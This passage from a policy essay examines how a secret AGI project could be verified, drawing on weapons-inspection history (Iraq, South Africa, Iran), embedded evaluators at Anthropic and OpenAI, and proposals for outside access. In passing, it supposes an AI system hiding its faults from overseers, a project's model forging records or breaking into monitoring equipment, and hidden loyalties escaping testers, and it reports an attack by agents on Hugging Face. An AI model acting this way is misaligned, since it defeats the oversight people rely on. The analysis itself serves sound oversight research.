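Research ideas may be the hardest thing to control. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually want to test its ideas on more chips. Inspectors could then review the training code at large monitored sites for undeclared methods. An AI system might review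 the code and report only violations, if both sides trusted it and the host could not fool it.

Inspectors' work would get harder as AI progresses toward AGI. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project needs chips but few scientists, so there are fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. The project's own model might also help it forge records or break into monitoring equipment.

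### Which methods could reach a hidden project?

The readiness estimates in the table come from a small group of researchers. Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of theirs and called their assumptions "very optimistic". They assumed governments would act as urgently as the United States did after September 11. Two years have passed since they made these estimates without an effort on that scale, so a range of one to five years should be counted from when serious work begins.

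| Method | Estimated readiness | Main job | Use if the project's existence is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site inspections | Inspections immediately, register in under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Assuring outsiders | Needs an agreement |
| Remote checks of chip location | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Assuring outsiders | Needs an agreement |
| On-chip records, network taps and sensors | Avoidable until research advances (Baker and colleagues) | Assuring outsiders | Needs an agreement |
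| Random re-running | 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Assuring outsiders; leadership in part | Needs an agreement |
| Secure tests of the model | 1–4 years for the hardware, 1–5 for better tests (Scher and Thiergart) | Technical error; assuring outsiders | Needs an agreement |
| Whistleblower program and interviews | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | All three in part | Formal schemes need an agreement, but people can still leak |
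| Challenge inspections | Legal model exists (Scher) | Assuring outsiders; leadership in part | Needs an agreement |
| Satellites and human sources | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Assuring outsiders | Available now |
| Complete system for data center rules | Five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Assuring outsiders | Needs an agreement |

Most of these methods mainly assure outsiders. They are less useful for finding technical errors, because inspectors can learn little about a model's faults from a one-word answer from a sealed data center.

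How much outside inspectors can constrain a project's leadership depends on the rule they are verifying. A cap on training binds a president as well as his engineers, but an order to make the model obey him personally might not break any international rule. A whistleblower could tell inspectors about such an order only if negotiators had included it among the things staff may report. Even then, the inspectors could inform other governments but could not overrule the president.

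Few of the methods work on a project whose existence is secret unless the host has already signed an agreement. Foreign agencies can take photographs, trace money and recruit informants, but they cannot install a sensor in a building whose purpose the host denies.

The host would not necessarily have to admit to an AGI project, because an agreement could cover every large group of AI chips in the country, whatever its owner or purpose. A leader with a secret project would then have to declare its chips under a false description, which inspectors might expose by re-running the declared work, or keep them off the register, which would mean buying thousands of chips without leaving a trail from the factory. This is a good reason to write the rules about chips instead of projects, and to agree on them before anyone has a project worth hiding. If a government refused to sign, or shut inspectors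 out of a particular building, other states could reasonably treat the refusal as a warning, but they would not know what was inside.

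## What weapons inspections found, missed and cost

Throughout the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, visited Iraq's main nuclear research center twice a year without noticing that Iraqi scientists were doing secret weapons work on the same site. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the IAEA checks that they keep the promise. The agency's record should be judged by the test applied earlier to intelligence agencies, in which a failure counts as unfixed if it returned after a reform meant to prevent it.

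### The buildings next door

According to Thorne (1992), a former IAEA official who worked on Iraq, inspectors at the Tuwaitha research center were allowed to see the two research reactors, small fuel laboratory and storage facility that Iraq had declared. Together these took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors confirmed that the declared nuclear material was still there. In other buildings there, and at plants elsewhere, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. One of their methods used huge electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had.

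American intelligence also failed to learn how far the program had gone, as Coe and Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Its extent became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, an IAEA team chased trucks carrying the magnets away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

The rules had not required inspectors to ignore the other buildings. In the early 1970s, South African diplomats proposed limiting inspections to material governments declared, and other countries rejected the idea. According to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*, the IAEA then gradually came to do much the same thing in practice. The IAEA later published an admission that "the whole community" had been mistaken, because a meaningful system has to look for activities a state is hiding.

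The reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries sign on top of their existing inspection agreements. Countries that sign must describe every building on a nuclear site, along with uranium mines, enrichment research and factories that make certain equipment. Inspectors can demand entry at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if already on the site. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next door. They can also take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium.

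Hidden programs still turned up after 1997. An Iranian exile group exposed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Libya admitted to a weapons program in 2003, and in 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. The protocol was not in force in any of the three countries at the time. South Korea brought it into force in 2004 and within months disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium in 2000. The reform therefore seems to help where governments accept it, but by the strict test it has not fixed the failure, because the governments that most need inspecting can decline it.

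### A treaty without inspectors

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. The country went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which officially worked on medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

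There were no inspectors, so this failure counts against unverified promises more than against inspections. It also weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 15 years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. The earlier whistleblower estimate assumed that people decide independently whether to report, but these employees all feared the same police, and most knew only their own part of the work.

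Adding inspections to the convention has proved difficult, partly because the technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the surrounding plant may contain valuable commercial secrets. He draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how such technology affects cooperation between states. Political disputes, including those over export controls and defensive research, also contributed. Daley places AI somewhere between fermenters and missile silos, because a large data center is easy to see but the same chips can serve a chatbot, a spy agency or a weapons program.

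### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors had their greatest success in Iraq, where they had failed before. After 1991 they dismantled its nuclear program and destroyed many other weapons. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. They returned on November 27, 2002, under a new Security Council resolution. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, and a separate UN commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The figures come from the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

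| | IAEA | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 237 | 731 |
| Sites visited | 148 | 411 |
| Sites new to inspectors | 27 | 88 |
| Result by mid-March 2003 | No evidence of a revived nuclear program | No evidence of continued or revived weapons of mass destruction programs, but some banned missiles and parts |

UN inspectors carried out 968 inspections in Iraq in less than four months, most without warning. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) found no convincing sign that Iraqi officials knew in advance where the teams were going. IAEA staff also drove about 8,000 kilometers with radiation detectors and sampled Iraq's main rivers.

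The inspectors could test claims that American officials could only argue about. The 2002 intelligence estimate had treated Iraq's aluminum tubes as probable centrifuge parts, but the IAEA examined factories and documents and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. It also concluded that papers describing a uranium sale from Niger were forgeries. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council that teams checking claims about mobile germ factories had found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. After the invasion, American-led investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programs by 1996, though Saddam Hussein hoped to resume them once sanctions ended.

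The inspectors' main advantage was being in Iraq. While they were shut out, the IAEA had studied satellite images, which it called "no substitute for on-site inspections". American analysts had relied largely on assumptions. Coe and Vaynman explain that these analysts thought Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Analysts who reason this way will find it almost impossible to discover that a country has nothing to hide.

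The inspectors also had records from the 1990s to compare with what they saw. The earlier inspections had been slow to expose Iraq's germ weapons. Coe and Vaynman credit the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law in August 1995 with exposing them. But inspectors had already noticed that Iraq was importing far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed, and in July Iraq had admitted to making biological agents. An unexplained purchase of AI chips could give inspectors a similar lead.

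It also mattered that the inspectors reported to a Security Council whose members disagreed about the war, because no single government could dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. Blix later wrote that he had privately suspected Iraq of keeping banned weapons, but he still reported what his teams found. American analysts shared his suspicion but worked for an administration that had already announced its conclusion.

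However, a report of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Inspectors also found no violation at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. In 2003 they had seen much more, but UNMOVIC's list of unresolved questions was no shorter when it left, and it had conducted only 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested. The IAEA estimated that it needed another two to three months to give credible assurance about nuclear weapons. The inspectors had done well at finding facts, but they had no power over what governments did with them. They withdrew on March 18, and the invasion began within two days.

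### Reconstructing South Africa's arsenal

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and had since dismantled them. The country's diplomats had once argued for limiting inspections to declared material, and its bomb program had gone uninspected. The IAEA had to decide whether the government had declared all its bomb material. Officials had destroyed most of the weapons program's documents before the announcement, so the inspectors relied heavily on the enrichment plant's operating records.

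Uranium can be counted years later because enrichment neither creates nor destroys it. A plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.71 percent is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and separates it into a rich product and a poor waste. If F is the weight of uranium fed in, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the weight of the product is:

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

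Suppose a plant enriched 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235. It would make about 46 kilograms of product if the waste contained 0.3 percent uranium-235, and about 57 if the waste contained 0.2 percent. A false or careless figure for the waste could therefore hide 11 kilograms of bomb material, so inspectors have to measure the waste as well as read the logs. In South Africa, the IAEA did this kind of work and found no sign that the government had kept anything back.

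South Africa was an unusually easy host because it wanted the inspectors to succeed. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that the inspections of weapons programs in South Africa, Iraq and Libya had different mandates and tools, and that later inspectors have only very general summaries of how their predecessors worked. In interviews published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a participant recalls that he and two colleagues informally coordinated some of the cases, and complains that he sees little such coordination now.

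It would be harder to verify that a government had shut down a secret AGI project. Inspectors could add up chip-hours and electricity to estimate how much computation the project had done, much as they did with uranium. But copying a model uses up nothing measurable, and deleting it leaves no waste. Inspectors might establish that the project had trained one large model and still be unable to rule out a hidden copy.

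### What inspectors learn by accident

Inspections have a drawback even when they work, because people looking for one secret see others. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon, another wants to stop it, and any agreement has to satisfy both.

The inspecting side needs a good enough chance of catching a cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within a given period, and let τ be the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Coe and Vaynman assume that a success becomes known at once. Leaving aside their discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if:

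[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from a successful weapon, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, inspectors need to detect at least a third of unfinished attempts when λ is 0.1, and at least seven-eighths when λ is 0.2. The faster a secret project can succeed, the larger the share inspectors must detect, which is a problem for inspecting AGI projects. If a finished AGI could also stay hidden, inspectors would need to catch 40 percent of all attempts, finished or not, in the first example and 90 percent in the second.

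A state will refuse inspections that reveal so much about its defenses that the other state would do better by attacking. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting state and is safe for the inspected one, and sometimes no such level exists.

Coe and Vaynman's best example is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites connected to Saddam's security, and senior American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons.

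Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the two countries would have avoided war. The first claim is plausible, but the events of 2003 count against the second. The IAEA reported that Iraq was by then giving its inspectors access to every site they requested, including presidential compounds, "without conditions or delay", and the United States invaded anyway.

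The Security Council tried to fix the spying problem when it replaced the earlier commission with UNMOVIC in 1999. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments, and Blix wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence but receive none in return. No similar use of the teams for spying in 2002 and 2003 has become public, although news reports in 2004 alleged that Western agencies had tapped Blix's phone. The reform appears to have worked, but it was tested during less than four months of inspections.

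States have sometimes avoided the trade-off between verification and secrecy by checking less. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s, American negotiators first demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anytime and anywhere, then realized they did not want Soviet inspectors roaming American factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower checks, including a sensor at one factory that could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

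Daley applies this reasoning to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare their large AI training runs. Reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, which data centers serve the military and where a country is short of equipment. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them work out these secrets, perhaps years later from stored data. A worried host would then restrict the data, and politicians on the other side would cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

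Daley's remedy is to design checks so that the host can confirm what inspectors collected and kept, a property he calls "filterability". The missile sensor and the one-word answers from a jointly guarded data center fit this approach, though he concedes that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. He also reminds engineers that governments decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither figure came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

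### When the host says no

The main objection to external verification is that inspectors also depend on the leadership of the state they inspect. A president who can dismiss an inspector general can also keep foreign inspectors out of the country. Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the IAEA's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and found that some could be used for AI without the host state's permission. Her strongest candidate is a public database of news, patents and chip shipments. But a full inventory of a data center's hardware would require an official body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists.

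Iran shows how much can be lost when a host refuses inspections. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States later joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

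Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. It has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). He said an interim deal gave his agency access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister denied that Iran planned to provide it (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

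That month the IAEA's board ruled that Iran was breaking its obligations, and on September 9 it voted 23 to 3 to report the country to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action there is unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the vote.

The situation had not improved by late November. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA admitted in a confidential report of November 13 that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Six days later, Grossi told the board that Bushehr was the only place his staff had inspected in the last quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused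 Iran of "stonewalling".

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, because the attacks had interrupted the inspections (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and the argument leaves out why Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a level with little civilian use. But any country hosting inspectors would notice that two countries with an interest in the inspections bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model. If a government expects its rivals to bomb a declared data center, it has a strong reason not to declare one.

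### Is an expulsion a useful alarm?

Defenders of external verification reply that a leader cannot throw out inspectors quietly. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a state that closes itself to inspection can expect an immediate response, while one that cheats in secret may gain time. Three interruptions of inspections give some idea of how well such a warning works.

| Case | What outsiders knew at the time | What proved to be true | What happened next |
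|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, December 1998 | Inspectors had left and could not return | Iraq had no revived weapons programs | Four years without inspections, then an invasion |
| North Korea, December 2002 | The government had expelled inspectors and broken their seals | It was working on a bomb | A nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Iran, June 2025 onward | Access to key sites had stopped, and a known stock of uranium was missing from view | Not yet known | A second war and a report to the Security Council |

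In all three cases, other governments learned of the problem almost at once, so the claim about visibility is well supported. They also knew what they could no longer monitor, down to the amount of uranium in Iran. The alarm was much less reliable as evidence of guilt. North Korea was guilty, but Iraq had no banned weapons programs and was protecting other secrets.

Expelling inspectors is stronger evidence of cheating when honest governments rarely do it. Suppose that other states think there is a 20 percent chance that a host is cheating, and that 60 percent of cheating hosts would expel inspectors. If only 5 percent of honest hosts would do so, an expulsion should raise other states' estimate to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 percent. If 30 percent of honest hosts would do so because they fear spies or bombs, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent. Inspections that reveal fewer unrelated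 secrets would make an expulsion more informative, because honest hosts would have less reason to expel inspectors.

The public can also learn that an internal auditor has been dismissed. News of the American inspectors general's dismissals spread the same night, and within weeks the public learned that Gabbard had removed the officials who wrote the Venezuela assessment. If a project's existence is secret, though, the auditor's post would probably be secret too, so outsiders wouldn't learn of a dismissal and their estimate would stay at 20 percent. The reply is therefore strong for hidden projects and fairly weak for announced ones.

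The signal a government sends by expelling inspectors also has a gap, because it can expel them only if it has let them in. A secret AGI project that no agreement covered would have no foreign inspectors, so its leaders would never have to send that signal.

Leaders can also weaken inspections gradually. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022 and barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in September 2023. The IAEA reported each step, but no single step forced other governments to respond. Daley wants parties to an AI agreement to decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, such as tougher inspections or a loss of market access.

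If a government expelled inspectors from a large data center, other governments would probably have less time to respond than they had with nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first bomb almost four years after it expelled inspectors, and other governments still failed to stop it. A government with a large data center would already have the chips and might need only months to finish training a model.

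## Letting selected outsiders into a secret project

An outsider who already works inside a project can raise an alarm much sooner than an inspector who has to arrange a visit. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began to admit embedded assessors, who work for independent organizations but get some of the access that the developer's own staff have. Neither company runs a secret government project, but their agreements are the best available guide to how such a project might admit outsiders. The value of any such arrangement depends on who chooses the outsiders, what they may see, whom they may tell, and who can remove them.

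### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while developers are still training it or using it internally. It cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack happened much earlier in development than any final test.

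On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives up any veto over METR's reports but can still remove information in a few preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

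METR's first reports from inside Anthropic came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. It is a good sign that METR could publish this disagreement.

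Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For these reports the company could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it described in October. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so other scientists can tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, so her rule would expose her own colleagues to criticism.

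OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table shows how they compare with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk teams see | Its own reports, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
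| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | One report, with redactions and nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

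These terms are better than OpenAI's old ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025), published a year earlier, includes contract excerpts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Now OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. It can also ask for a delay, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants a chance to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole, but a long delay could make a warning useless.

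The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

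*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related rule under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but an engineer with no documents would have to hope that OpenAI confirmed a story that was damaging to the company.

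In every case the company chose the assessor and can end the arrangement. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this objection a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and added that METR's staff have close social ties to the people they assess. METR discloses these ties. Anthropic's power to remove METR is the more serious problem, because it would remain even if METR's staff were strangers to the people they assess.

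Funding could also become a problem. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. That arrangement may not last as demand grows, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

### If a government classified the work

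Classification would override most of these rights. METR can publish under its agreement with Anthropic, but a company cannot authorize anyone to reveal a state secret. The assessors would need clearances, which the leadership could refuse. They would probably have to submit their writing for official review, even after they left. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

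The assessors would also lose the right to tell readers that something was missing. METR's readers know that Anthropic removed evidence, and roughly what it concerned. If a project's existence were secret, there would be no public report in which readers could notice gaps. Transluce already has a small version of this problem in its pilot, because it may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and every model in a secret project might be used only internally.

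Outside assessors could still do technical work inside a secret project. They could examine a training run, disagree with the project's engineers and put their reasons in writing. They would also risk less by objecting than a government engineer would, because they would have an employer to return to.

Assessors could also still report to a body outside the project, if Congress provided for it by law. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A statute could similarly send an assessor's full findings to the congressional intelligence committees, and require the project to notify them whenever it removed an assessor or refused access. The committees would then have a source of information besides the agency's own account. Without such a law, assessors in a classified project would be another check within the executive branch,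 though one with more engineering skill.

### A British institute and American models

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, already tests another country's most advanced AI. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI also reported working with both institutes, in a reply printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

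The institute's staff are external verifiers, unlike METR, because no American company or president chooses them or can dismiss them, and they can report what they find to their own ministers. But they have worked on models that companies agreed to share, and companies can stop sharing. The US government can also stop the sharing, through export controls like those of June 2026 and perhaps through the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409.

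A recent exchange of letters shows how little an ally's legislature can demand. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026, because the redacted material could help other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. His request is reasonable, since a committee can read a secret without publishing it. But British legislators were asking a private company for a favor, and they would have less chance with an American military project.

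Testing by an ally can assure that ally, but it would do much less to assure a rival. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for some 80 years, and Britain would probably benefit from an American lead in AI. Chinese officials would therefore suspect that British testers who found a threatening capability might keep it quiet. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that an American model is harmless to it, and that testers would clear a harmless model 90 percent of the time. If allied testers would also clear a threatening model 60 percent of the time, out of loyalty or lack of access, their approval should raise Beijing's confidence that the model is harmless from 50 percent to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If China's own inspectors would clear a threatening model only 20 percent of the time, their approval would raise it to 82 percent.

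An alarming report from an ally would be much more persuasive than a reassuring one, because it would go against the ally's interests. British testers could therefore warn the world about an American project more easily than they could vouch for it.

Rivals have sometimes inspected each other. In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both ran uranium enrichment programs outside full international inspection. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, still operating today, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. But this followed several years of reconciliation, during which each country's president visited the other's once-secret enrichment plant. The United States and China are far from that level of cooperation on AI.

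### Ten thousand outside researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants far more outsiders to have access to such a project. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the AGI secret for months while they use it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would then check whether those systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

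Kokotajlo thinks this would most likely end in disaster. Hurried developers will make mistakes, some of which will cause the AI system to try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A few overworked people who want the project to succeed are likely to miss these mistakes or explain them away. If the system is sound, the same small group will have unprecedented power, which Kokotajlo expects to tempt even well-meaning people. They might, for example, ask the system how to avoid a trial for risks they took earlier.

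He also explains why internal checks might fail even without a plot. A project's leaders have good reason to bring the president in early, since a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. Once the president is in on the secret, he is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also can't judge the technical argument himself, and will hesitate to consult many experts because each one might leak.

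Kokotajlo would have companies and governments commit to several forms of openness:

- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use, without receiving the weights.
- The developer would publish its best internal test scores once its models passed a set level.
- It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission.

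He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He is less sure of these measures than of the argument for them.

The main objection, which readers of Kokotajlo's essay raised, is that disclosure would speed up competitors. Test scores would show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money, and rivals could train their own models on the project's model outputs. Kokotajlo once held a similar view. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what is happening whatever the American public knows. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

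One reader answered that American companies are probably worse at spying on each other than the Soviet Union was at spying on the bomb project, so they would learn more from disclosure. Another thought that investors and people in the industry mostly know already, while the public can dismiss what it hears as hype. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it, at least, takes seriously the danger of helping competitors.

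The history of the bomb also supports Kokotajlo's argument less than he suggests. Stalin's spies had told him about the American project during the war, but he gave the Soviet project top priority only in August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Rivals may react more strongly to a public success than to a spy's report. A single national project would have no domestic competitors to help, though, so for a government the objection is mostly about foreign ones. That makes it a stronger objection to publishing detailed methods than to publishing a safety case.

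His plan is good at finding faults that show up in a model's behavior, since thousands of people would try things the project's own testers had not thought of. It is weaker against hidden loyalties. 10,000 people who could only query the model might all miss them, as one team did in the experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite.

### A project run by several governments

If several governments ran the project together, no single government would control its appointments. The original Manhattan Project was partly an arrangement like this. In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the bomb against third parties, or share information about it with them, without the other's consent. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

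Britain's veto did not restrain anyone, because British officials readily consented in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan. A year later Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the Quebec agreement, passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain. The partnership also showed that admitting more people can weaken security, since the British team included Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, though there were Soviet spies among the Americans at Los Alamos too.

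A modern version would need firmer terms. The host's legislature would have to approve the treaty, so that it could not later undo the agreement unknowingly. Each partner could appoint some of the auditors, and nobody could dismiss an auditor without every partner's consent. The partners could also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key, so that no government could start the model alone.

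The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. With three internal checks and a 30 percent chance that the leadership would disable them all, the chance of total failure was about 31 percent. Suppose that disabling the checks also required the agreement of two partner governments, and that each would independently agree 30 percent of the time. The chance that all the checks are disabled would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, and the chance of total failure to about 3.5 percent. But whichever country hosts the data center could send soldiers to seize it. If a leader determined to disable the checks would do that half the time, the chance of total failure would rise to about 17 percent, although the partners would know about the seizure at once.

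Partners can assure each other in this way, but a project run by a group of allies might alarm a rival more than a national project would, because it would have more money and chips. Inviting the rival to join would solve that problem, but it would also give the rival the technology.

### Records for later inspectors

A government that refuses to admit any outsiders could still preserve evidence for people who arrive later. The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short digital fingerprint. Each new record in the project's log would be combined with the previous fingerprint:

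hₜ = H(rₜ, hₜ₋₁)

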